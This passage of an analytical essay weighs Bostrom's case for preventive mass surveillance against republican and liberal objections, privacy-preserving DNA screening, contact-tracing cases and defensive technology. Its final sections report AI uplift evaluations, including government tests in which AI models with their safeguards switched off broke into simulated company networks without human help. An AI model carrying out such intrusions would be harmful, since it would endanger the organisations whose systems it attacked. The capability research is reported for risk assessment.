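Pettit's republicanism, however, accepts state powers such as taxes, police and courts as long as citizens effectively control them, because officials then cannot interfere at will. A standby system therefore dominates people unless they could stop its misuse after someone had switched it on. Citizens can vote out a government that raises taxes, but a government that could identify every opposition organizer within hours might never have to face another fair election.

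People who think of freedom only as the absence of interference reply that the slave loses nothing in practice if the master will certainly never interfere, and that if he might, the problem is the probability that he will. This would turn the republican objection back into an estimate of risk. The reply is not fully convincing, since the slave has no recourse if the master changes his mind, and that seems bad in itself. But the reply raises the question of how much weight to give to a power that is extremely unlikely to be used.

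The republican argument can also support surveillance. If anyone could build Bostrom's easy bomb, each person would have an unchecked power to kill their neighbors. Pettit cares about domination by private persons as well as by the state, so a republican could not accept that situation. Someone living among eight thousand potential bombers might reasonably prefer a single power that the public had some hope of controlling. That reasoning applies once the bomb exists. Setting up the standby system earlier would create a power over everyone to prevent another that might never arise.

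A strict liberal can use only part of this argument. Rawls's list of basic liberties does not include freedom from domination, so a follower of Rawls would have to show that the unchecked power makes the listed liberties insecure. That should not be difficult for freedom of association or the political liberties, which are worth little if they depend on a ruler's goodwill.

### Whether surveillance feeds the danger

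Bostrom concedes in another note that stronger policing or global governance could in theory make civilization more vulnerable, for example if leaders with new surveillance powers were more prone to foolish decisions. Two other writers give more specific reasons to expect this.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that the apocalyptic residual is not a fixed group and proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of it. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a young astrophysicist in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who watches Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. She comes to despise humanity, and when she later receives a warning not to reply to an alien civilization, she invites it to invade. Ćirković recommends working against totalitarian movements and helping people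 to leave them. He warns that expanded surveillance and policing could radicalize more people even if the government means well.

A novel is weak evidence about how many real people would react this way, and this one also has an American billionaire who turns against humanity because of his ecological beliefs. But a modest version of the claim is plausible, since victims of state persecution sometimes do want revenge.

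How much this matters depends on how well the surveillance works. Suppose it doubles a residual of 8,000 people who could each destroy a city. If the police stop 99 percent of them, 160 attackers get through instead of 80, still far fewer than the 8,000 who would get through without surveillance. If the police stop only half, 8,000 get through, and the surveillance has no net benefit. With a pathogen that needs only a single release, police who stop 99.99 percent of attackers still have a 55 percent chance of missing at least one, and doubling the residual raises that chance to 80 percent.

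Bostrom can partly answer this with his earlier estimate that halving the residual would reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 percent. If that is right, doubling the residual should raise the risk by a similarly modest amount. He therefore can't consistently dismiss efforts to shrink the residual while being very worried about enlarging it. Ćirković's readers can treat a larger residual as decisive only if they reject Bostrom's assumption about future weapons.

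Maxwell Tabarrok is more concerned with what the surveillance state itself would do. In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, he borrows the idea from AI risk research that agents with very different goals tend to seek power, because power is useful for almost any goal. A world state that exists to prevent catastrophe can't do so once it loses power, so it will have to find and crush dissent. Tabarrok thinks at least 15 percent of humanity would probably resent and resist such a state. If the state killed them all, it would reach Bostrom's threshold for devastation. He also expects the state to find scapegoats and to suppress harmless inventions, because new industries create rivals for power, just as merchants and manufacturers became rivals to Europe's feudal landowners.

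He adds that a state of this kind would have little use for inventions that merely improve ordinary lives. It would want nuclear weapons, killer drones and powerful AI to stay more powerful than everyone it ruled, so it would be actively looking for the technologies Bostrom calls black balls.

Some readers of the essay pointed out that Bostrom analyzes these measures without recommending them all things considered. Another reader thought that a state might need unusually strong surveillance only for a dangerous period, and could give it up afterwards. Tabarrok replied that this is true only if there is a reliable way to take the powers back, and that the incentive to keep power is the reason to doubt that there is. Another reader suggested that a state with sufficiently powerful AI would not need to execute dissenters, because they could not threaten it. That may well be true, but a state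 that can safely ignore all opposition already has the permanence that the objection is about.

Tabarrok's 15 percent is a guess, and people who resent a government usually put up with it, so the step from resentment to mass killing is the weakest in his argument. His point about weapons is stronger, since Bostrom himself suggests that a global authority might keep a nuclear arsenal in case a state tried to rearm. An authority without rival states would have less reason to race for better weapons, although Tabarrok notes that some of the deadliest wars in history took place inside a single state. His argument applies less to a treaty body that only inspects laboratories, because such a body would have no population to control.

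Another question is who would run the system. In 2020 the political scientist Nathan Sears explored how states might adopt a policy of "existential security". Hobson and Corry (2023) respond in *Existential security* by asking whether this would safeguard humanity or globalize power. Their question is pressing for Bostrom's proposal because he says that, as far as the VWH is concerned, a single dominant superpower would be enough. A danger to all humanity could give the strongest state a reason to police everyone else, and weaker states would find it hard to dispute the danger if the evidence had to stay secret. Their citizens would then live under a power they could not vote out, which is what republicans mean by domination.

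### Can safeguards keep the key from turning?

Bostrom first replies that engineers and lawmakers could design the system to resist misuse. He suggests structured transparency, under which several independent parties would have to give permission before the system could operate and each official would see only what a legitimate task required. He thinks there might be no fundamental barrier to building surveillance that is both highly effective and "somewhat resistant" to other uses.

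This is the only one of his replies that answers the republican objection. If independent bodies could stop an official from using the system at will, its existence would give that official much less power over other people.

Requiring several institutions to approve use of the system can work well on paper. Suppose five institutions each independently have a 90 percent chance of approving its use in time in a genuine emergency, and a 10 percent chance of approving an abuse. If all five must agree, they will almost never permit an abuse, but they will activate the system in only 59 percent of genuine emergencies. If any three are enough, they will activate it in about 99 percent of emergencies and permit fewer than 1 percent of abuses.

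These figures hold only if the five institutions decide independently. Their errors are likely to coincide if one ruler appoints all their members or if they all panic at once, which are also the two cases Snowden and Sanchez had in mind. Cryptography can prevent an official from opening a file without the other keys, but a government could still replace the software in the next update or order the keyholders to cooperate.

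Bostrom lists further problems in a note. Someone may subvert a well-intentioned project while it is being built, and flaws may appear only after a period of normal operation. Even if the system works perfectly, it may inspire other countries to build versions without the democratic safeguards. A democracy that developed a cheap and reliable Panopticon would have shown every autocracy how to build one, and the safeguards would be the easiest part to leave out.

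Safeguards probably lower the risk, especially if they limit what the equipment can physically collect. If the NSA had tapped only the cable landings, as Binney wanted, a later director would have had to spend years building new equipment to reach most domestic traffic. But a standby system that has to be ready for unforeseen attacks would already contain almost everything a tyrant would need.

### Would a calm project forestall a worse one?

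Bostrom's second reply is that a surveillance project may carry a significant risk of totalitarianism without increasing the overall risk of it. If a society does nothing now, a frightened or badly motivated government may build something worse in a crisis. A project that begins in calmer times might prevent that.

The reply is somewhat persuasive. If a few cities were destroyed, people would not spend long debating warrants and audits. Surveillance is also growing without a plan, because each new use is convenient. If most of the equipment is going to exist anyway, building it deliberately under good rules could be safer than letting it accumulate gradually without any.

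But Bostrom also says that a reliable system for watching everyone would take many years to build. If so, courts, journalists and voters would have time to recover from a panic before a government starting from nothing could finish one. If the system were already on standby, the government could start using it the same day. Snowden feared that a leader would use a crisis to turn on a system that already existed, and building one in calm times would make that possible.

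The forestalling reply therefore works best for a lasting crisis. If attacks continue for years, the government will finish its crash program, and people would have been better off with a system built carefully in advance. They would have been safer with no system if the crisis turns out to be a single terrible attack or a false alarm. Bostrom claims only that building the system calmly in advance "might" reduce the risk, which is true.

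### Is the remaining risk worth bearing?

Bostrom's third reply is that even if the project increases the risk of totalitarianism on balance, protection against Type-1 threats might be worth the increase. He does not estimate either risk, but an example with invented numbers shows how to compare them.

Suppose that surveillance averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have a 0.16 percent chance of happening each year. Over 50 years the chance of catastrophe it averts is

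1 − (1 − 0.0016)^50,

which is about 7.7 percent. If the system adds a 0.1 percent chance each year of a lasting tyranny, the same formula gives a cost of about 4.9 percent, and surveillance comes out ahead. If it adds 0.3 percent a year, the cost is about 14 percent, and surveillance does more harm than good. A difference of one-fifth of a percentage point a year, which nobody could measure, reverses the answer.

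The catastrophe figure somewhat favors the case for surveillance. It comes to about 15 percent over a century, which is close to Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 for all existential risks together, and watching individuals would do little about some of those risks. But Bostrom's threshold for devastation is much lower than existential catastrophe, so the risk of reaching it is presumably higher. The tyranny figures are also high. Caplan's 5 percent, spread evenly over a thousand years, is about 1 in 20,000 a year, and 0.1 percent is twenty times that. But Caplan counted only world regimes that last for a millennium, and he did not assume that anyone had built a Panopticon.

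The example also treats the two disasters as equally bad. If the tyranny were permanent and civilization recovered from the catastrophe, many people would consider the tyranny worse. At the lower tyranny risk, surveillance is worthwhile only if a tyranny is less than about 1.6 times as bad as the catastrophe, and at the higher risk, only if it is at most slightly more than half as bad.

The forestalling reply can change these results. Suppose that without the calm project there is a 0.5 percent chance each year of a crisis that leads to a crash program, and that 30 percent of such programs end in lasting tyranny. That is a yearly risk of 0.15 percent. If the calm project removes all of it, its net effect on the risk of tyranny is much better:

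| Tyranny risk from the calm project, per year | Panic risk it removes, per year | Net effect on tyranny risk over 50 years | Catastrophe risk averted over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | none | adds about 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | removes about 2.5% | 7.7% |
| 0.3% | none | adds about 14% | 7.7% |
| 0.3% | 0.15% | adds about 7.2% | 7.7% |

Surveillance now reduces both dangers with the lower figure, and with the higher one it goes from a clear loss to a very slight gain. But if a ready-made system raised the share of crises that end in tyranny from 30 to 40 percent, the calm project would add 0.05 percent a year instead of removing 0.15 percent. Surveillance would still be slightly ahead in the lower case, by 7.7 to 7.2 percent, and the higher case would be worse than before. The result depends mainly on how governments with such a system would behave in a panic.

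### Why a strict liberal rejects the sum

A strict liberal could point out that these numbers do not favor surveillance very clearly, but the more basic objection is to the procedure. The comparison is Learned Hand's formula again, with tyranny counted as an additional harm, and the government that wants the power will usually supply the estimates.

The sum also omits the near-certain loss of liberty while the system works as intended, since it includes only the chance that the system will lead to tyranny. An economist would add that loss as a third term. A strict liberal would say this repeats the mistake of letting a large enough gain outweigh liberty.

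In his third reply, Bostrom says the added risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting to stabilize civilization "or for the sake of other benefits" that effective surveillance could bring. Elsewhere he lists less crime, milder punishments and more social trust. Liberals who accept surveillance to protect liberty can at least consider taking the risk to stabilize civilization, since catastrophe also destroys liberties. But they would have to join the strict liberal in refusing to accept a greater risk of tyranny for everyone in return for benefits such as less crime.

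Rawls allows comparisons between one loss of liberty and another, so a strict liberal could rewrite the example to count only liberties. The probabilities would be just as uncertain, and Rawls would still ask officials to show from the actual situation that free institutions could not cope, which a yearly risk of 0.16 percent does not establish. If the figure were accurate, though, refusing to build the system would leave people with an avoidable 1 in 13 chance of catastrophe over 50 years.

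## The case for narrow or privacy-preserving monitoring instead

Many people who take the danger seriously think something milder than mass surveillance would work. If they are right, a society doesn't have to choose between mass surveillance and that 1 in 13 chance. Some want to monitor a few dangerous materials and services instead of people. Others would use cryptography to limit what the watchers can learn, or focus on defenses so that a successful attack kills fewer people.

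### Watching orders instead of people

The best-developed example is the screening of DNA orders. A laboratory can order a stretch of DNA by sending its sequence to a manufacturer. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) notes that when scientists first built an infectious virus from synthetic DNA in 2002, the material cost more than $10 per base pair, or letter of the genetic code. The price has since fallen more than a thousandfold, and the number of people with the necessary skills has grown from dozens to many thousands. Those people still need the DNA, so suppliers can check their orders for dangerous sequences without watching anyone at home. Some researchers propose monitoring AI chips and data centers for similar reasons.

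Members of an industry consortium already voluntarily screen an estimated 80 percent of the world's synthetic DNA. In November 2026 the US government made screening a condition of federal research money. According to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit security group, federally funded life scientists will have to buy from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides, verify their customers, report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI, and keep records for at least eight years.

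This is fairly clearly regulation in Rawls's sense, because it favors no doctrine and buying DNA is not a basic liberty. Freedom of thought plausibly includes scientific inquiry, but biologists can still publish and argue as they like, and approved laboratories can still order pathogen DNA. It is more reasonable to object to the penalties, because one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution, which may make universities overcautious.

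A later administration can revise the policy without asking Congress. A hostile government could lengthen the list of forbidden sequences, or study the customer records to learn a good deal about who works on what in biology. But it would learn almost nothing about anyone's religion or politics, so a tyrant would gain much less from taking over this system than from taking over a network of cameras.

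The US policy on synthetic DNA also leaves a lot out. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a news report in *China Science Daily*, quotes the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt, who welcomed the policy but regretted that it covers only researchers with federal funding. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that it applies only in the United States and that pathogens can be altered without synthesizing DNA from scratch.

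Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to the American market. That would provide some of the global coverage Bostrom wants without an authority that can overrule free peoples. But the coverage would be patchy. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, hope that by 2030 more than 80 percent of suppliers will screen both orders and customers, and that 90 percent will recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Even if the industry meets both targets, it will fall far short of the near-perfect reliability Bostrom asks for.

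### Structured transparency

Screening raises privacy problems of its own. A drug company's order may contain a trade secret, and a public list of every dangerous sequence could help attackers. Structured transparency, which Bostrom mentions as a possible safeguard for the Panopticon, is meant for problems like these. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) defines a system as having this property to the extent that it enforces rules, set in advance, about who can know what, when they can know it and what they can do with it. One of the paper's examples is the bomb-sniffing dog, which lets its handler find out whether a bag is safe without learning anything else about what is in it.

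Most ways of sharing information give people little control over what they reveal or how it is used. Someone who receives a copy of a file can use it for anything, which Trask and colleagues call the copy problem. It is also hard to share one fact without sharing others, which is known as the bundling problem. A driver's license that proves its owner is old enough to drink also shows their name and address. Appointing an overseer helps with both problems, but the overseer then needs oversight too.

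They divide structured transparency into five components and illustrate each using the example of a letter. The last column applies the components to SecureDNA, the free screening system that Baum and colleagues describe.

| Component | What it provides | In a letter | In SecureDNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | People can process information without seeing it. | The envelope | Key servers handle only disguised fragments of an order. |
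| Output privacy | Recipients cannot work back from the result to other facts. | Leaving private details out | The main answer is "accepted", "alert" or "denied". |
| Input verification | Recipients can check where information came from. | The signature | Certificates identify the supplier and, for approved pathogens, the researcher. |
| Output verification | Recipients can check that nobody tampered with the processing. | The wax seal | A signed, dated record shows which version of the hazard list the system used. |
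| Flow governance | People with a stake in the information can keep others from changing its use. | A safe that only the recipient can open | Several servers share the secret key, but one foundation issues the root certificates and the software. |

Flow governance matters most for the turnkey objection, because a system that fully meets the other four conditions today could still serve a different purpose next year if one official can rewrite the rules. Trask and colleagues also describe their tools as "morally agnostic". For example, a company could analyze people's online activity with flawless encryption and use the results to manipulate them.

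### One DNA order, step by step

Suppose a customer orders a gene. The supplier's software cuts the sequence into short overlapping fragments, some only 30 base pairs long, and translates it into short pieces of protein. The software must then check whether any piece matches a known hazard without revealing the pieces to anyone else.

The supplier could scramble each fragment with a hash function, which is easy to compute and hard to reverse, and compare the result with a scrambled list of hazards. But the fragments are so short that somebody could hash every plausible one and look up the answers. SecureDNA therefore adds a secret key *k*. If *M* is the hash of a fragment, the supplier chooses a random number *β* and sends *M*^*β* to the key servers. They apply the key and return

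(*M*^*β*)^*k*.

The supplier then removes *β*, which leaves *M*^*k*. The supplier never receives *k*, and the key servers never receive *M*. No server holds the whole key. In the paper's illustration, any three of the five servers can do the calculation together.

Finally, the supplier sends *M*^*k* to a database of hazards that SecureDNA has scrambled with the same key. After this, each party knows something different:

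- **The customer** knows whether the supplier will fill the order.
- **The supplier** knows the whole sequence, which it needs to make the DNA, and whether any of it is hazardous.
- **The key servers' operators** know how many fragments the supplier checked, but not what they were.
- **The database's operator** knows the length of the order and possibly whether it has fragments in common with other orders. If there is a match, the operator also knows which scrambled entries it involves.
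- **The state** learns nothing from the cryptographic check if the order is harmless.

What the state learns about a dangerous order depends on the law. Under the American policy, federal authorities receive a report, and the supplier must keep customer records no matter how good its cryptography is.

Legitimate researchers can still get dangerous DNA. A laboratory developing a poultry vaccine can ask its biosafety officer for a digital token that covers avian influenza. When someone uses the token, the system notifies the head of the laboratory, the biosafety officer and the institution's lawyers, without having to involve the police.

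Baum and colleagues tested the screening system on 67 million base pairs of DNA that real customers had ordered. It would have refused 0.41 percent of the genes, all of them closely related to a listed hazard. They estimated that fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide would initially be refused, and that $50,000 of central hardware could screen all the world's orders for five years. By comparison, Bostrom's Panopticon would cost over a trillion dollars a year.

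### What could be proved, and what rests on trust

The physicist Michael Nielsen wonders whether surveillance in general could offer such guarantees. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), he asks for "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress catastrophic risks while preserving at least the liberties people have today. He uses "provably" loosely, to cover mathematical proofs where they are possible and very strong practical safeguards elsewhere.

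Nielsen thinks many better ways to organize surveillance remain untried, though he offers no design. His reason is that most surveillance agencies have had little outside oversight and no effective competition, have rarely shared their work with organizations that had different motives, and were usually designed to put the regime first. He is also surprised by how little harm Apple, Google and the US National Security Agency seem to have done with all they know. That is weak evidence, because people may never discover that someone has misused their data, and Apple, as he acknowledges, has no power of life and death over him. He also says surveillance is naturally a monopoly, which makes it harder to see where the competition would come from.

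Nielsen says people should be extremely hesitant to accept a surveillance regime like the one Bostrom describes, and he suspects there are alternatives. He is also uneasy that technical solutions of every kind transfer power to the people who build them.

Proof covers only part of SecureDNA's security. Cryptographers have proved that its method of sharing the key works even if some of the servers are malicious. But *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025) examined the actual software and found that the servers could not verify which supplier they were communicating with, a flaw the developers have since fixed. Users must still trust the SecureDNA Foundation in Switzerland to generate the key, create the root certificates and release the updates. Some of the system's monitoring also uses software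 that outsiders cannot inspect, and no program can make a supplier screen its orders.

The list of hazards is a harder problem. The design lets scientists add new threats secretly to keep them from attackers, but this also prevents the public from checking that everything on the list is a pathogen. That is tolerable in DNA screening because a customer whose harmless order keeps being refused will complain, whereas a person whose conversations matched a secret list might never find out.

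DNA is also unusually easy to screen, because software can look for exact matches with known sequences and their predicted variants. Software that searches video for preparations for an unforeseen attack has no comparable reference to match against. Engineers might prove that a particular program analyzed the video and released only its conclusion, but they could not prove that the conclusion was correct.

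Most people cannot check a cryptographic proof, so someone who must wear a microphone may well keep quiet whatever the experts promise. Privacy technology therefore does less than it may seem to in turning a restriction of liberty into a regulation of it.

### Contact tracing as a test

The COVID-19 pandemic allowed a rare comparison between a contact-tracing system that protected privacy largely through a promise and one that relied more on its design. Singapore launched its TraceTogether app in March 2020. Phones running the app exchanged temporary codes when they came near each other and stored them for 25 days. If someone tested positive, the health ministry could collect the codes from that person's phone and match them to other people's phone numbers, because the ministry had issued the codes.

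In June 2020 the minister in charge, Vivian Balakrishnan, said the data was purely for contact tracing. The following January another minister told parliament that the police could obtain it for criminal investigations, and Balakrishnan confirmed they had already done so in a murder case. After a public outcry, parliament limited police use to seven categories of serious crime.

The codes stayed on each phone until the ministry asked for them, so there was no central record of everybody's meetings for the police to access, though people often tell the story as if there were. Singapore's criminal procedure law had let the police demand the data from the beginning, so the promise was wrong when the minister made it.

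Apple and Google built their system so that health officials could not identify anyone's contacts. Each phone broadcast random codes that it had generated itself. People who tested positive could choose to upload the keys behind their codes, and every other phone downloaded those keys and checked privately for a match. Health authorities ran the servers that held the uploaded keys, but there was no central record of who had met whom. In 2021, however, researchers found that Android phones were copying the codes into a log that some preinstalled apps could read, and Google had to issue a fix.

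The design proved more reliable than the promise because the government had no means of compiling a list of contacts that a minister could hand to the police. But Apple and Google could still change the rules. In April 2021 they blocked an update to the official app for England and Wales because it would have asked infected users to share the venues they had visited. Their decision protected privacy, but it also meant that a public health service had been overruled by two companies that British voters could not remove.

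Safeguards that require independent parties to agree, as Bostrom's would, can fail if all the parties go along with an improper request. This happened in Germany with the check-in app Luca, which encrypted its records so that a venue and the local health office both had to help unlock them. German law barred the police from using the records. But in late 2021, when police in Mainz were investigating a man's fatal fall outside a restaurant, the health office simulated an infection there and the restaurant released its data. The police then contacted 21 possible witnesses. The prosecutors later apologized.

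The comparison is of limited help to defenders of surveillance. The Apple and Google system could work without informing officials because the person who received the warning usually wanted it and could act on it alone. A system for catching bombers has to inform someone other than the bomber, so it must be able to identify people against their will, a capability Apple and Google left out.

### Making attacks matter less

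Defensive technology avoids most of these difficulties. Bostrom already recommends speeding up protective inventions as part of his principle of differential technological development. In a 2023 essay, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a related program called d/acc, for defensive or decentralized acceleration. He wants to favor technologies such as air filtration, vaccines and more secure software, which help people protect themselves without putting anyone else in charge.

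Tabarrok argues in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* that most dangerous inventions have several possible antidotes. Vaccines, protective equipment or stronger immune systems could each defeat a bioterrorist, and surveillance is just one more option. If a black ball has one antidote and the two are invented in random order, the black ball comes first half the time, but with four antidotes it comes first only one time in five. Tabarrok concludes that faster progress across many fields can make the world safer. This assumes that antidotes exist and that people will deploy them. Bostrom thinks there may never be an antidote to nuclear weapons.

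Defenses such as filters, masks and vaccines are especially useful against a pathogen that could kill billions from a single release, the threat against which policing has to be most reliable. Suppose each patient would normally infect three others. If the defenses together prevent slightly more than two-thirds of infections, each patient infects fewer than one other person on average and the outbreak dies out. If that average is 0.8, a release that infects 1,000 people leads to about 5,000 infections in total. The police could then miss several attackers without civilization collapsing. For a more contagious disease, in which each patient would normally infect 15 others, defenses would have to prevent over 93 percent of infections.

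This could even discourage some attackers. Punishment does not deter the apocalyptic residual, but a person willing to die to kill millions may see little point in killing a few dozen. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) is named for this idea, and its plan for the United States combines DNA screening with early detection, attribution, medical response and stronger supply chains. Gronvall likewise calls screening one tool among many and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

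These defenses need funding, and Nielsen notes that neither Bostrom nor Buterin explains how to make them profitable. Clean air in an office also protects strangers whom the workers would otherwise have infected, so markets supply less of it than people need. Nielsen suggests taxing technologies that endanger others, and he supports efforts by Buterin and others to design new ways of funding public goods. Governments can also buy the equipment, as they buy other kinds of defense.

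Even a strict liberal can support air filters and vaccine stockpiles, because they restrict no basic liberty. Air filters would also give a later ruler no power over anybody. Compulsory vaccination would be different, because it affects the integrity of the person. Detection needs some care too, since officials who sample sewage for viruses could also test it for illegal drugs.

### Bostrom's reply

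Bostrom supports many of these measures, but he says their protection "covers only special subsets of scenarios, and might be temporary". The designers of SecureDNA agree that it might be temporary. They think screening may keep pandemic agents out of most people's hands for many years, but that AI protein-design tools will gradually undermine it, because a newly invented hazard may not resemble anything on the screening list. According to NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, Google DeepMind has developed a way to watermark AI-designed proteins, which could help suppliers judge what they are making. A watermark will help only if the designer used a tool that adds one.

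But narrow measures can achieve more together than his reply suggests. In the earlier example with 8,000 attackers, a Panopticon that stopped 99 percent of them would still leave 80 million dead. The toll would be the same if controls on materials stopped 90 percent of the attackers and defenses reduced the deaths from each remaining attack by 90 percent. Neither measure would have to be nearly as reliable as the Panopticon. The example does assume that the attackers who evade the controls are not also the ones best able to defeat the defenses.

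Bostrom's point about coverage is harder to answer. If his easy bomb were possible, governments would have no supplier to regulate, and no filter could stop the blast. A government that relies on narrow measures is betting that the next black ball will resemble a pathogen more than that bomb. The bet seems reasonable for biology, since officials already know which materials to watch and which defenses to buy.

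## Whether AI creates the vulnerability, and who would have to be watched

The next black ball could also be an AI system, or something that AI helps people make. That would support watching everyone only if the danger is a Type-1 vulnerability, because Bostrom expects preventive surveillance to help mainly against that type.

### Sorting the dangers

An AI system that could teach a lone attacker to make a pandemic virus would create a Type-1 vulnerability. It would only have to make a rare skill available to people who lack it. Bostrom's 2019 paper does not single out this danger, but in his 2024 Clearer Thinking interview he gave a similar example, in which AI short of superintelligence helps someone design a biological weapon.

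AI could also help people discover new weapons. Nielsen calls simple, cheap instructions that could wreck civilization "recipes for ruin", and he points out that people rarely find dangerous weapons by chance, but by understanding nature well enough to know where to look. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium dust. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire and would find the idea absurd until they had learned a good deal of chemistry. Then one of them could set the whole landscape alight. Software that sped up their chemistry would lead them to this discovery sooner. Nobody knows whether Earth has such recipes. Nielsen calls the more hopeful view the Friendly World Hypothesis, and he thinks disagreement about it underlies many arguments over the risk from AI.

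The race to build superintelligence is a different problem. In a note to his paper, Bostrom describes a leading developer who must either launch a system before it is safe or lose the lead to someone willing to take greater risks, which he classes as a Type-2a vulnerability. Suppose a company thinks its system has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it launches now and a 2 percent chance after another year of safety work. It also expects a careless rival to launch within the year, with a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. Launching now then looks like the responsible choice. If an authority could hold both companies back until the careful one had finished its safety work, the risk would fall to 2 percent. Cameras in private homes would make no difference, because the companies decide when to launch.

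Bostrom's Type-0 covers accidents by well-meaning developers only if they would have gone ahead even with perfect coordination, because they wrongly believed that the benefits exceeded the risks. He imagines that the Manhattan Project scientists had found a 1 percent chance that a nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere. They would have liked ten more years to study the question but would have feared that Hitler might not wait. Bostrom counts that as Type-2a because the rivalry causes the danger. By the same test, a company that releases a poorly tested AI system because a competitor is close behind has a Type-2a problem, even though it means no harm.

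Bostrom ties the strength of his case to the probability of the VWH, but the different scenarios that make up that probability support different remedies. Someone who sees a 20 percent chance that AI will devastate civilization, with nearly all of that risk coming from a race between developers, has a strong reason to want those developers controlled but almost no reason to want freedom tags.

Bostrom allows that better surveillance might help indirectly with Type-2a dangers, for example by making arms treaties easier to verify, but he thinks it could just as easily make those dangers worse. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), which he wrote with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman, shows how even openness between rivals can do harm. In its model of an AI race, the danger grows as the teams learn more about one another's progress.

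The argument that AI justifies universal monitoring therefore depends mainly on the Type-1 claim that AI will let individuals or small groups cause devastation. Some evidence about this claim now exists, mostly from biology and computer security.

### What AI has done for novices in the laboratory

The most direct evidence in biology comes from a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to work alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 76 could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

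Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6 percent) in the internet group. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks and on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

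These results are mildly reassuring about the AI of mid-2025, but those models are now well over a year old. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, and nobody had to combine the steps into one project, so the trial is little evidence of who could do all of it at home.

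Bostrom's even spread over orders of magnitude, which he used to estimate the benefit of a smaller residual, also gives a rough idea of how much an effect of this size would matter. On the same scale from 1 to 8,000, multiplying the number of capable attackers by *m* raises the chance of devastation by about

log *m* / log 8,000.

The increase is just under 4 percentage points for *m* = 1.4 and about 11 for *m* = 2.62, the top of the range. If AI produced a hundred times as many capable attackers, the increase would be about 51 points. Small improvements in novices' skill therefore matter much less than a large jump would.

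The calculation treats success at a laboratory task as success at an attack, but an attack takes many steps. If AI made each of five steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, an attack that required all five would be more than five times as likely to succeed. The trial found no sign of this compounding, but with only nine successes on the core tasks, it was very unlikely to detect any.

Anthropic publishes a report called a system card with each major release of its Claude models, and recent cards suggest that newer models are more dangerous. The cards use two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could in effect replace the rare experts a group would need to develop a new one.

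In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5 between the same thresholds in July and did the same for Mythos 5.1 in September, though "with some uncertainty". In November it judged that Mythos 5.2 was still below CB-2. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that the tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump.

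CB-1 is the threshold that concerns people with little training, but it covers weapons that already exist. Governments can prepare vaccines or treatments for some known agents, and DNA suppliers can check orders for their sequences. A new pathogen would be closer to Bostrom's black ball. For new pathogens, the company is most worried about organizations with money and staff. These are a developer's judgments about its own products. If they are right, AI is making more people dangerous, but nobody has yet shown that it would let one untrained person start a pandemic that devastates civilization.

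### What AI has done for hackers

AI has improved faster at breaking into computers. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can attack simulated company networks without human help. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December the two OpenAI models had broken into a much harder network in every completed run. AISI had not planted a way in, so the models had to find their own. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The median run cost $168.

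The conditions favored the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. So the result doesn't show that a customer using the public version could break into a well-guarded company. In a separate test on real software and hardware, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model solved 39 percent of hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the "Elite" category.

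Still, AI's cyber capabilities are growing quickly. In February, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models can reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, or increasing almost sixfold each year, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Newer models have since exceeded that projection. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the December result by telling organizations to reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

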